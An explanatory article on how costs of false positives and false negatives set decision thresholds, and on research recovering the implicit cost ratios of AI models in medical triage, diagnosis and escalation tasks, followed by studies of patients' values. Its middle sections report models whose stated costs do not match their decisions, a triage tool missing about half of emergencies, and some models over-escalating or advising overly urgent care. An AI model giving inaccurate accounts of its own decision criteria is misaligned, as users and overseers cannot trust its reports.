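# Eliciting a user's own costs of error before an AI acts or advises

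## How do the costs of two kinds of error turn a probability into a decision?

A person deciding under uncertainty can make two kinds of mistake, acting when there is no need to or failing to act when there is. A bank, for example, can freeze a card over a payment the cardholder really made, or let a thief's payment through. People differ in how bad they find each mistake, even when they agree on the facts. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain, gives a rule for combining a probability with the costs of the two mistakes. The rule does not supply those costs, and the obvious source is usually the person who will bear them.

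AI assistants now advise people on health, money and other matters, and some act on a user's behalf. An assistant that does not know a user's costs of error still has to set a threshold for acting, and any threshold implies an assumption about how bad each kind of mistake is. The alternative is elicitation, which means finding out a person's probabilities or values through questions or choices. It is hard to discuss whether and when assistants should do this without first understanding the rule that turns a probability into a decision.

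### From two costs to a threshold

The decision is whether to act, for example by freezing a card, starting treatment or giving a warning, when a condition such as fraud or a disease may or may not be present. Acting when the condition is absent is a false positive, and failing to act when it is present is a false negative. The cost of an error is how much worse off a person is after it than after the right choice in the same situation. If a thief has already taken 50 units from an account and will take 20 more unless someone freezes the card, the cost of not freezing it is 20, because the first 50 are gone either way. Costs need not be in money, and Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, also counts wasted time and the severity of an illness.

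Now let p be the probability that the condition is present, c_FP the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative. Someone who acts can only make the first mistake, which happens with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting (the average over many such cases) is (1 − p) × c_FP. Someone who holds back can only make the second, at an expected cost of p × c_FN. Acting is at least as good when

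(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

Collecting the terms in p gives c_FP ≤ p × (c_FP + c_FN), and dividing gives

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. Dividing its top and bottom by c_FP gives 1 / (1 + cost ratio), where the cost ratio is the cost of a false negative divided by the cost of a false positive. If the ratio is 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

Suppose an assistant sees a card payment with a 15% chance of being fraud and can freeze the card. A missed fraud costs the cardholder 20 units. A needless freeze costs 1 unit if the cardholder is at home and can use another card until morning, but 10 units if they are traveling and have no other card.

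| | At home | Traveling |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a missed fraud | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of a needless freeze | 1 | 10 |
| Cost ratio | 20 | 2 |
| Decision threshold | 1/21 (about 0.048) | 1/3 |
| Expected cost of freezing at 15% | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| Expected cost of holding back at 15% | 3 | 3 |
| Better action | Freeze | Hold back |

The payment is the same and so is the 15%, yet the right action for one cardholder is the wrong one for the other.

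Doctors often reason like this without the arithmetic. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts two cases. A clinician may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it is lethal and needs quick action, but clinicians want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the formula explicitly to whether a donated kidney should stay in the regular allocation sequence or be routed outside it. Its main results assume that wrongly rerouting a kidney is half as bad as wrongly keeping it in sequence, so the threshold for keeping it is 2/3. The study also reports results for cost ratios from 0.1 to 9, which is sensible because the threshold falls from 91% to 10% over that range.

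### What the ratio settles, and what the size of the costs settles

If both costs grow a hundredfold, the threshold doesn't change, because the factor cancels. Elkan says that a table of costs for two actions and two states has only one degree of freedom as far as decisions go. An answer like "about twenty times worse" is therefore enough to choose an action, even without units. Often the assistant only has to learn whether the user's cost ratio is above or below the ratio at which the two actions break even. At a 15% chance of fraud, that ratio is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7.

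The absolute size of the costs determines how much effort the decision deserves. On average, the wrong action costs the person at home 2.15 units more than the right one (3 minus 0.85), and it costs the traveler 5.5 more. If a unit is a cent, neither difference is worth a minute's thought. If it is a hundred dollars, a phone call is worth making, and so is asking about the user's costs if the answer might change the action.

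A cut-off of 50% is right only for someone who finds the two mistakes equally bad, so it can be rational to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. A system designed to be right as often as possible will still use that cut-off, and Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms do so implicitly because they maximize accuracy. At a 15% chance of fraud, such a system would leave both cards open, which suits only the traveler. At 40% it would still leave both open, which would be wrong for both customers, since even the traveler expects to lose 8 units by leaving the card open and 6 by freezing it.

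It is easy to get the ratio wrong by measuring costs from the wrong starting point. Elkan criticizes a cost table that came with a public dataset of German loan applicants. The table assigns the bank a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for a correct decision. Elkan calls this incoherent because a refusal leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the applicant is, so both entries for refusal should be the same. That is right as bookkeeping, but the table still leads to the right decision, because it measures each error against the best action for that kind of applicant. If the profit of 1 is moved to the entry for a repaid loan, where it belongs in the accounts, the bank should still refuse anyone whose chance of default is at least 1/6. The damaging mistake is to count the profit twice, as a cost of refusing and again as a gain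 from lending, which doubles the apparent cost of a needless refusal and raises the threshold to 2/7. A cardholder who tells an assistant how bad a fraud would be could make a similar mistake by naming the whole loss instead of only the part that a freeze would prevent.

### When the probability is off

The rule assumes that p is well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about 15% of the payments that a well-calibrated system rates at 15% turn out to be fraud. If the true share among those payments is only 3%, the person at home, whose threshold is 4.8%, gets a frozen card that should have stayed open, even though the costs and arithmetic were right. If the true share is 40%, the traveler gets the wrong action instead.

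A badly calibrated system can still be useful for ranking. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayesian classifiers, simple programs that treat each piece of evidence as independent of the rest. Their probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1, but they tend to put cases in the right order, so Elkan recommends finding by trial the score that corresponds to the desired threshold. This works well for one fixed cost ratio. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a system with a single cut-off only has to be calibrated at that cut-off, since the order of cases is enough everywhere else, but that a system used at several cost ratios has to be calibrated across the range. An assistant with many users is in this harder position, because its probabilities must be accurate near 5% for one cardholder and near 33% for another.

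*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) stresses that even good calibration describes only averages. Half the payments rated at 15% might have a 2% chance of fraud and the other half 28%. Freezing the card every time costs the person at home 0.85 units on average. A system that could tell the two groups apart would freeze the card only for the second, lowering the average cost to 0.56 units. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model's action follows from its own stated probability and the stated costs. The paper explicitly distinguishes this coherence from accuracy. A model can pass such a test even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated and far from the truth.

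### From Savage to the treatment threshold

The idea that errors have unequal costs, which statistics cannot supply, goes back at least to the statistician Abraham Wald. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli 2011) describes how Wald in 1939 gave each possible error a weight and insisted that choosing the weights was not a matter of mathematics or statistics. Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's work in 1951, defined the loss from an act as the difference between what it yields and the most any act could have yielded in the same state of the world. The cost of an error here means that loss. For people who have no probabilities to work with, Wald's rule was to keep the largest possible loss as small as possible. In the card example, following it would mean freezing both cards, however unlikely the fraud.

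Savage's own theory, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), uses probabilities again but makes them personal. His example, as retold in Buchak's *Decision Theory*, is a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg, which may be rotten, into an omelet. What she should do depends on how likely she thinks the egg is to be rotten and how much she minds losing the omelet, and both are up to her. Savage proved that if a person's preferences between acts obey certain axioms, those preferences are enough to recover both her probabilities and her utilities (numbers for how much she values each outcome). Methods that elicit probabilities and utilities from choices depend on results of this kind.

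The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought the threshold into medicine in 1975. They defined the benefit B of a treatment as the difference it makes to a patient who has the disease, and the harm H as the difference it makes to a patient who does not. They concluded that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H). B is the cost of a false negative and H the cost of a false positive, so B/H is the cost ratio. Their model assumes a single illness with a well-defined, effective treatment (Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, 1999, *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*).

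Doctors have made little use of the threshold model at the bedside. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, think that one reason is a misapplication. In the classic model, p is the probability of disease, and B is the effect of treatment on the disease's outcomes. Doctors misapply the model when they define the disease by those same outcomes. For example, a patient who has had one blood clot may take an anticoagulant to prevent another, but recurrence is diagnosed by the appearance of another clot, so the clot is counted in both p and B. In a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban, 7.1% of patients on placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3% on the drug, but the drug also raised the rate of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. With these figures, the classic formula gives a treatment threshold of 83% probability of disease, which no guideline panel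 would recommend.

Their repair is to take the predisposition to clots as certain and put the threshold on the risk of another clot. A doctor should treat when that risk exceeds the added bleeding risk divided by the share of clots that the drug prevents, 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%. This is the two-cost rule with a better choice of condition, which is that the patient will have another clot if untreated. If a bleed and a clot count as equally bad, needless treatment costs 0.048 and withheld treatment costs 0.812 − 0.048, so the rule gives the same 5.9% threshold.

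Djulbegovic and colleagues then add the patient's values by multiplying the bleeding risk by how bad the patient finds a bleed relative to a clot. Most patients consider a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers theirs to 0.3%. The calculation leaves out patients who would tolerate no extra bleeding, who should presumably never take the drug. The roughly twentyfold spread in thresholds between patients facing identical medical facts is a more solid result than the paper's claim that including values brings the model into line with practice guidelines. The guidelines sort patients by recurrence risks of 3%, 15% and 30% over five years, but the trial treatment lasted 6 to 12 months, so the two match only loosely.

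### Where two costs are not enough

Many real choices have a third option. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added a diagnostic test, which replaced the single threshold with two. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between. In *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025), the third option is a human reviewer who is never wrong. If the cost of a review is low enough for review to be worth using at all, the lower threshold is (cost of a review) / c_FN and the upper one is 1 − (cost of a review) / c_FP. In the paper's heart-failure example, these thresholds are 5% and 80%. Similar arithmetic applies to abstention, which means declining to decide because the risk of error is too high.

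A third option can also make differences in people's costs of error matter less. Suppose the assistant can text the cardholder to ask whether the payment is theirs, at a cost of half a unit, and the reply is always correct. The person at home should then get a text at any probability from 2.5% to 50%, and the traveler at any probability from 2.5% to 95%. At 15%, texting is the right choice for both, so the assistant doesn't have to find out which of them it is dealing with.

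The cost of an error can also vary from case to case. Elkan sketches a bank that loses the full amount when it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% when it approves a legitimate one. It gains 20 dollars by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses 20 dollars by refusing a legitimate one. With these figures, the formula gives the probability of fraud above which the bank should refuse a payment as about 40% for 10 dollars, 15% for 100 dollars and under 4% for 1,000 dollars. *Instance-dependent cost-sensitive learning for detecting transfer fraud* uses this principle to derive a separate threshold for each transaction. Setting a threshold is harder when the severity is unknown, as with a disease that may turn out mild or fatal. The cost of a false negative then has to be an average over the possible outcomes, and a person may well care about more than the average.

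Most people would rather have 100 dollars for certain than an even chance of 50 or 150, and Buchak observes that this preference does not seem irrational. The costs in the formula already reflect such caution if they are utilities in Savage's sense, but not if they are dollars or days of illness. Felder and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Risk Preferences*, show that risk aversion lowers the treatment threshold, because an effective treatment removes the worst outcome, being sick and untreated. Some theorists replace expected utility altogether. *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions*, for example, uses regret theory, which also counts the emotion of regret that people feel when they compare what they chose with what they passed up.

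Attitudes to risk can have a large effect on the threshold. In a laboratory experiment on medical treatment decisions, Mayrhofer and Krieger (2012), in *Patient Preferences and Treatment Thresholds under Diagnostic Risk*, found an average threshold of 29.3%, compared with 50% for a person indifferent to risk. They attributed three quarters of the drop to risk aversion and the rest to prudence, an extra caution that appears when the sick also face the risk of a second illness. Participants in effect counted a missed illness as about 2.4 times as bad as a needless treatment, although the outcomes taken at face value made the two equally bad.

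## What costs do AI models assume when nobody states them?

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature that can advise people how urgently they need medical care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within days, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Clinicians wrote 60 patient messages, and the team varied each in 16 ways, for instance by changing the patient's race or adding a friend's reassurance. The tool had to choose one of four lettered answers, from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department now". In 64 of the 960 variants, the physicians had agreed that the patient needed the emergency department at once. The tool told 31 of these patients (48%) to go there and the other 33 to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

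False alarms were much rarer. Excluding borderline cases, where the physicians accepted either of the two most urgent answers, 512 variants described people who did not need the emergency department. Based on Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplementary tables, the tool sent about 50 of them (10%) there. None of them had a complaint that could be watched at home.

A tool with this record behaves as if a needless visit were worse than a missed emergency, but the two rates alone can't establish that it weighs the costs that way. It may have put the probability of an emergency far too low, which would have led it to hold people back even if it weighed a missed emergency heavily. Its explanations suggest that it had not simply overlooked the danger. For one asthma patient, it described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor ventilation, but discounted this because the patient could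 still speak in full sentences.

The sample of emergencies is also narrow. All 64 variants describe either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. The tool missed none of a further 128 variants describing stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis or a torn aorta.

### Recovering a ratio from choices

A system recommends an action, at least roughly, when the probability exceeds some threshold t. This threshold corresponds to a cost ratio of (1 − t)/t, so the system's choices imply a ratio even if nobody gave it one. A decision-maker's revealed cost ratio is the ratio that best explains its choices, given its own stated probabilities. The default loss is the set of error costs that a system applies, openly or not, when the user has stated none.

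Inferring the costs a model assumes from its advice requires its stated probabilities. Suppose a model advises someone with chest pain to stay at home. If its stated probability of an emergency is 2%, the advice is consistent with treating a missed emergency as 40 times as bad as a needless trip. If the probability is 40%, the same advice implies treating a missed emergency as less than 1.5 times as bad.

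In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore ask a model about each case in two separate conversations. They ask only for the probability that the patient has the condition in one, and only for a decision in the other, so that the model can't adjust one answer to fit the other. They then look for the costs that make the whole set of decisions most probable, given the model's stated probabilities.

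They don't expect the model to follow its threshold perfectly. Their fit uses a logit model, a standard tool in economics for choices that are partly systematic and partly noisy. For a choice between acting and holding back it has the form

probability of acting = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = [p × c_FN − (1 − p) × c_FP] / β

The bracket is the expected cost of holding back minus the expected cost of acting, and β measures the noise. At the decision threshold, the two expected costs are equal, so d is zero and the model acts half the time. As d grows, the model acts more often.

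With costs of 18 for a false negative and 2 for a false positive, and β set to 1, the threshold is 10%. Under the formula, the model then acts in 27% of cases it gives a 5% probability, 50% of those at 10%, and 98% of those at 30%. If both costs are a tenth as large (1.8 and 0.2), the threshold is still 10%, but the model acts in only 60% of cases at 30%.

This is also why the method recovers only ratios. Multiplying the two costs and β by ten doesn't change d, so it doesn't change any choice. A model that chooses decisively might have large costs or little noise, and no number of observed choices can show which. Yamin and colleagues fix β at 1 by convention and report only the cost of one error relative to another. This ratio is enough for choosing an action, but it doesn't show how much a model "cares" about a patient in absolute terms.

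A less obvious restriction is that the costs must be the same for every case in a task. If the analyst could assign a new cost ratio to each patient, some set of ratios would explain any behavior, including coin flips. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds this restriction into a test of whether a model's stated probability can count as the belief behind its decision. If it can, the decision should not help predict whether the patient is really ill once the probability is known. In the paper's medical tasks the decisions did help, so the models had used information that their stated probabilities left out. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

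### Four diagnostic tasks

The revealed-preference study used four such tasks. Two, on structural heart disease and diabetes (including prediabetes), used real patient data. The other two, on fever and colic in children, used probability models that clinicians had specified. The researchers tested three models from 2025: GPT-5 (at its high and minimal reasoning settings), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. A model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, so the fit included a third cost, for deferring.

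To measure coherence, they counted how often a model made the decision that minimized expected cost, given its stated probability and a particular set of costs. They did this with the costs inferred from the model's choices and again with the costs the model named when asked.

| Model | Costs the model named | Costs revealed by its choices | Revealed costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt | Revealed costs, with error costs stated in the prompt |
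|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% | 77% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% | 74% |

The second column shows real but imperfect coherence, and it makes some models look more coherent than they are. In several tasks a model deferred almost every time, which is easy to fit by assigning deferral a cost near zero. Such a policy is predictable, but it reveals little about how the model weighs a missed disease against a false diagnosis, because the model rarely risks either.

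The more striking result, shown in the first two columns, is that models usually named a much higher ratio of false-negative to false-positive cost than their decisions implied. In the diabetes task, none of the decisions made by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its named costs, while 98.6% matched its revealed costs. The revealed costs have some built-in advantage because the researchers fitted them to those same decisions, but fitting so few parameters can't by itself produce a gap that large. Asking a model again with a specific patient in view did not help much, as its decisions then matched the named costs in 28% to 60% of cases.

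Yamin and colleagues conclude that models can't reliably describe the costs behind their decisions, but the wording of their prompts allows a milder interpretation. They asked models what the relative costs *should* be when designing a clinical decision support system. A model could answer that sensibly and still decide differently, just as a doctor might believe in ordering fewer scans and order them anyway. They also described deferral as sending the patient for further testing, whereas in the decision task a model deferred by answering "No" when asked whether it could make a decision, with no mention of tests. Part of the mismatch between stated costs and decisions may therefore come from differences between the two questions. Either way, asking an assistant what costs it thinks are right is a poor way for a user to find out which ones it will apply.

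The third column shows that a model's default costs can easily change, even when the information added to the prompt doesn't mention costs. When the researchers added each model's own probability estimate from the other conversation to the decision prompt, the models became more decisive, and their revealed cost of deferring rose relative to that of a false positive. Supplying the true probability had a similar effect.

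They also checked whether unreliable probabilities explained the ratios. Adding random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the typical revealed ratio by at most 2.5%, and averaging five repeated answers changed it by less than 2%. These checks cover only random error, so a model whose stated probabilities were all too high or all too low would still yield a distorted ratio.

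### Stating the costs

The researchers next wrote specific costs for false positives, false negatives and deferral into the prompt and fitted the ratios again. Most of the ratios moved toward the stated ones, but by very different amounts. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land close to the target, meaning that the remaining gap was at most 20% of the original one. With minimal reasoning, its ratios tended to fall short of the target, while Llama's tended to overshoot. Some ratios moved the wrong way. This happened in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and most often for DeepSeek-R1. The last column of the table shows that each model's decisions under these prompts remained fairly coherent with its new fitted ratio, which could differ from the one in the prompt.

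For each case, the researchers predicted how far total losses would fall if the model fully adopted the stated costs and kept its probabilities the same. This prediction correlated only moderately with the actual improvement (0.56). The correlation rose to 0.91 when they instead used the costs the model actually applied after being given the stated ones. Some of the rise is automatic, because they had estimated those costs from the same decisions whose results they were predicting. Still, it suggests that models lost much of the possible benefit by adopting the stated costs only partly, and less of it by choosing erratically.

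Giving a model the true probabilities also changed the costs revealed by its decisions. When the researchers assumed those costs would stay the same, the improvement they predicted had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvement (−0.26). The correlation rose to 0.75 when they accounted for the change in costs. An engineer who gives an assistant better forecasts may therefore unintentionally change its trade-offs too.

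### Emergency triage

In July 2026, members of the same group returned to the ChatGPT Health cases and applied the method to them. They reduced the four letters to one decision, whether the patient should go to the emergency department now. Their main analysis excluded the 384 borderline variants, leaving 576, of which 64 are emergencies. An expanded set of 1,248 adds the borderline cases, counted as emergencies, and the original study's textbook emergencies and extra scenarios about suicidal thoughts. They always used the expanded set to recover cost ratios, because that step compares a model's decisions with its own probabilities and doesn't require a physician's judgment.

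The group tested two models from each of three companies: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5, and the Flash and Pro versions of DeepSeek V4. Each model ran at three reasoning settings, from none to high, for a total of 18 configurations. As before, the group asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care in one conversation and for a yes or no in another. The baseline prompt didn't mention costs, while seven other versions included a cost ratio, ranging from 1:100 (a missed emergency is a hundredth as bad as an unnecessary visit) through equal costs to 100:1.

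All 18 configurations were good at telling sicker patients from less sick ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the main analysis, every configuration had an AUROC of at least 0.95. With the borderline cases included, AUROCs were between 0.86 and 0.94, as one would expect given that physicians were divided on many of the labels.

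Yet when nobody stated any costs, the revealed ratios varied widely from model to model and even between reasoning settings of the same model. Two assistants could therefore rank the patients in a waiting room in almost the same order and send quite different numbers of them to hospital. Neither medical exam scores nor AUROC would reveal this difference, because neither measures the threshold. In most configurations, a single ratio described the decisions well, with 80% to 100% of them consistent with the model's own probability and its revealed threshold.

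Stating how bad each error was changed the models' decisions, and the newer models did better than those in the May study. Configurations that reasoned before answering generally came close to the threshold the prompt implied, which ranged from about 9% when a missed emergency was ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit to about 91% when the reverse was true. Configurations with reasoning switched off responded only weakly, with thresholds in a narrow and rather low range. They kept sending people to the emergency department at modest probabilities of an emergency, even when the prompt made unnecessary visits the far worse error. A cautious patient might never notice this problem, but a patient with good reason to avoid a needless trip would get advice suited to a cautious one.

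Most of these models were poorly calibrated, so even one that applies a stated ratio perfectly may produce the wrong balance of errors. The group's remedy, like Elkan's, is to find the threshold by trial. A hospital chooses a target ratio and keeps whichever threshold gives the lowest total cost on cases its own clinicians have reviewed. This threshold can differ from the formula's, and between models, because it corrects for how much each model overstates or understates risk. If that amount changes, the threshold is no longer valid.

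The group could not rerun ChatGPT Health because the product was no longer broadly accessible and its system prompt and exact reasoning settings were never public. They used GPT-5-mini instead, the model on which the tool reportedly ran. Of the models tested, its decisions at medium and high reasoning also agreed best with the tool's published ones. They plotted the rates of caught emergencies and false alarms that GPT-5-mini's probabilities would give at every threshold, and marked the tool's own rates, 48% and 10%, on the same chart.

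The tool's mark lay toward the end of the curve that belongs to low cost ratios, where a system avoids unnecessary visits but misses more emergencies. The group attributes a substantial part of the misses to this, and a prompt stating different priorities could in principle have prevented them. But the mark also lay below the curve, which means that GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed the tool to catch more emergencies with the same share of false alarms. No single cost ratio explains that shortfall. It might come from worse probabilities inside the product, erratic decisions, or different thresholds for different complaints.

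Four levels of urgency need three thresholds, each with its own cost ratio, and the original results give some support to the idea that these thresholds differ. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the tool sent 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to a doctor instead, mostly at a later date and never to the emergency department. It therefore leaned toward more urgent care at the boundary between home and doctor, but toward less urgent care at the boundary between doctor and emergency department. The researchers suspect that the tool generally favors the middle of the scale, perhaps because extreme cases are scarce in the training data. If they are right, the low ratio at the top of the scale reflects a tendency to avoid extreme answers more than any weighing of harms.

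### How far a default depends on the question

A low ratio may also depend on how the tester collects the answers. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran six frontier models on the four basic vignettes behind the 64 emergencies. The models missed 17% of the emergencies with the original prompt, which required them to choose a letter even if they would normally ask questions first. They missed 50% when a patient described the same facts in everyday language and they replied in ordinary prose, and 21% when the same everyday message ended with a demand for a single letter.

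The prose answers were less negligent than the 50% suggests. Every answer counted as a miss told the patient to see a doctor soon, typically the same day, and many added instructions such as going straight to the emergency department if a glucose reading came back high. Across all 60 vignettes, three fifths of the prose answers made the next step depend on something the patient had yet to check or report. A scorer who has to reduce such a plan to one letter will often record a miss. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the scorers read it. They also did not test ChatGPT Health itself or the 16 variants of each vignette, so the 52% miss rate still describes what that tool did with those prompts in that week of January.

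A revealed ratio therefore describes a model's default only for a particular way of asking. The July study required yes-or-no answers, which allowed a clear threshold to be fitted. When a person chats about their symptoms, the model replies with paragraphs of conditional advice, and it isn't clear that the same threshold applies.

Defaults also vary with the subject. In tests with psychiatric messages, frontier chatbots recognized nearly all emergencies but recommended overly urgent care for many people at low or intermediate risk, the opposite of ChatGPT Health's error with asthma.

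The same holds outside medicine. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models predict hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences, then choose between acting on the prediction and handing the case to a human. The prompt gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on similar cases. From the models' choices, they estimated each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it would hand over half of its cases. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. If an unneeded handover costs as much as a needed one, GPT-5-mini behaved as if a wrong action cost about twice as much as a handover, and GPT-5-nano as if it cost about eleven times as much. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the estimate exceeded 100%, so no finite cost of error explains how often they handed cases over. Neither a model's size nor its family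 predicted its threshold. A company that switches to a newer model could therefore unintentionally change how often its system asks for help.

### What a revealed ratio says about a model's values

A revealed ratio describes a model's choices relative to its own stated probabilities. For example, a model might double every risk, stating 20% when the true chance is 10%. If it refers patients from a stated 20% upward, its revealed ratio is 4. In practice it refers them from a true risk of 10%, as a well-calibrated adviser with a ratio of 9 would, so 9 is closer to what patients get, although 4 better describes how the model's statements and decisions fit together.

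Whether the 4 is also something the model *values* depends partly on how one defines values. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses interpretationism, the philosophical view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder test whether such predictions succeed, but don't argue that the view is correct. They gave a range of models 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases, in kidney-disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, some for a decision, and some for a decision under a stated threshold, a stated pair of error costs or a bet with equivalent odds.

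For the most capable models, a single number per case, which the researchers interpret as the model's degree of belief, was enough to predict the answers to most of the other prompts. This worked even for a type of instruction that was not used to fit the statistical model. Weaker models were much harder to predict this way. So for strong models it makes sense to split behavior into a belief and a set of costs, and the revealed ratio reflects more than noise.

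Preferences that predict a model's choices in one kind of task do not necessarily motivate its behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes, such as outcomes for countries or policies. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. But the paper reports that preferences that looked orderly in a questionnaire did not work as incentives for the models' behavior.

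The medical ratios call for similar caution, because several causes could produce the same yes-or-no answers. A low threshold for sending someone to hospital might come from training on cautious medical texts, a hidden instruction from the company, the wording of the question or a stable disposition to avoid harm to patients. Yamin and colleagues say that their method measures only outward behavior, not the mechanism behind it. A ratio also shifts when a model reads back its own probability, which counts against a fixed and deeply held preference, at least in the 2025 models.

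The default can still do harm. A person who asks whether to go to hospital bears the consequences of the threshold, however it arose, and it was set without knowing whether they live alone, can afford the visit or would rather make ten unnecessary visits than miss one they needed. The triage researchers therefore want systems to ask for the user's priorities or openly state the default they apply.

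## What has medicine learned from asking patients what matters to them?

Doctors faced this problem long before anyone built a triage tool. They recommend scans, drugs and operations whose consequences patients bear, and researchers have spent several decades asking patients how they weigh one kind of error against the other. These studies show how much patients differ from one another and from the professionals who advise them. Randomized trials have also measured the effects of asking patients what matters to them.

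### False alarms and missed cancers

*Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013) is a study of bowel cancer screening with CT colonography, a scan that can find both cancers and polyps (growths that may turn into cancer). A positive scan leads to a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. After a false positive, the colonoscopy is unnecessary, and the researchers told participants that about one in 500 colonoscopies perforates the bowel.

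The researchers used a discrete choice experiment, which infers people's values from a series of choices between described options. The participants were 50 health professionals and 75 patients aged 55 or over who were attending a London hospital for other reasons. They chose repeatedly between a standard scan and an enhanced one. For every 5,000 people screened, the enhanced scan would find one more cancer but also give up to 4,250 more false positives, depending on the question. The researchers recorded each person's tipping point, the largest number of extra false positives they would accept to find the extra cancer. A second set of questions did the same for polyps, which are far more common.

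A tipping point is a cost ratio. Someone who accepts up to 1,250 needless colonoscopies to find one more cancer treats a missed cancer as 1,250 times as bad as a needless colonoscopy, so they would want a colonoscopy if their chance of cancer were above 1/1,251, or 0.08%. The table converts the median tipping points of the 122 participants who completed the task in the same way.

| | Median false positives accepted per extra case found | Range of the middle half | Threshold implied by the median |
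|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, patients | 4,250 | 2,750 to over 4,250 | 0.024% |
| Cancer, professionals | 1,250 | 750 to 2,250 | 0.08% |
| Polyps, patients | 22 | 6 to 26 | 4.3% |
| Polyps, professionals | 6 | 2 to 10 | 14% |

The polyp figures are somewhat too high because Boone and colleagues applied the rise in false positives to all 5,000 people instead of the 3,750 without polyps. The corrected medians are about 17 and 4.5, and the corrected thresholds are about 6% and 18%. Patients and professionals still differ by the same factor, which is more than three.

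The median patient gave the highest answer on offer, so 4,250 is best read as a minimum. Taken literally, this answer makes the scan pointless, because the patient should have a colonoscopy whatever the scan shows. Even after a clear result from the standard scan, a person has about a 0.032% chance of cancer, which is above the median patient's threshold of 0.024%. For the median professional, whose threshold is 0.08%, the scan is useful because a clear result brings the risk below that level. At the stated rate of perforation, the patient's answer also means accepting eight or nine perforated bowels for each extra cancer found. Some patients may hold such values, but probably few had worked out what their answers implied.

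A quarter of the participants (30, of whom 27 were patients) preferred the enhanced scan at every level. The researchers expected some people to do this without thinking about the harms, so they added slides that repeated the harms whenever someone accepted the worst level. Of the 47 people who saw these slides in the cancer questions, 16 then named a limit. This suggests that about a third of the extreme answers were provisional, although showing the slides only after an extreme answer also implies to people that their answer was wrong.

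The people who still refused to trade were older, poorer and less educated than the rest, so discarding their answers as confused would have left such patients underrepresented. Boone and colleagues kept these answers and reported medians, which don't depend on how extreme the highest answers are.

Tolerance for false alarms is just as high in breast cancer screening. In *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results*, Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2000) surveyed 479 women with no history of breast cancer. They found that 63% thought 500 or more false positives were reasonable for each life saved, and 37% would tolerate 10,000 or more. The researchers put the real number between 30 and 200. Inexperience doesn't explain the answers, since 39% of the 76 women who had been through a false positive and a biopsy also accepted 10,000 or more.

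Only 6% of the women in the survey had heard of ductal carcinoma in situ, an abnormality that mammograms can detect and that may or may not become an invasive cancer. Doctors can't tell which cases will, so they treat almost everyone who has it, and some women undergo surgery or radiation that does them no good. After reading a short description of the condition, 60% wanted to take it into account when deciding about screening, whereas only 38% wanted to take false positives into account. A questionnaire that covered only missed cancers and false positives would have left out the harm that more of the women considered relevant.

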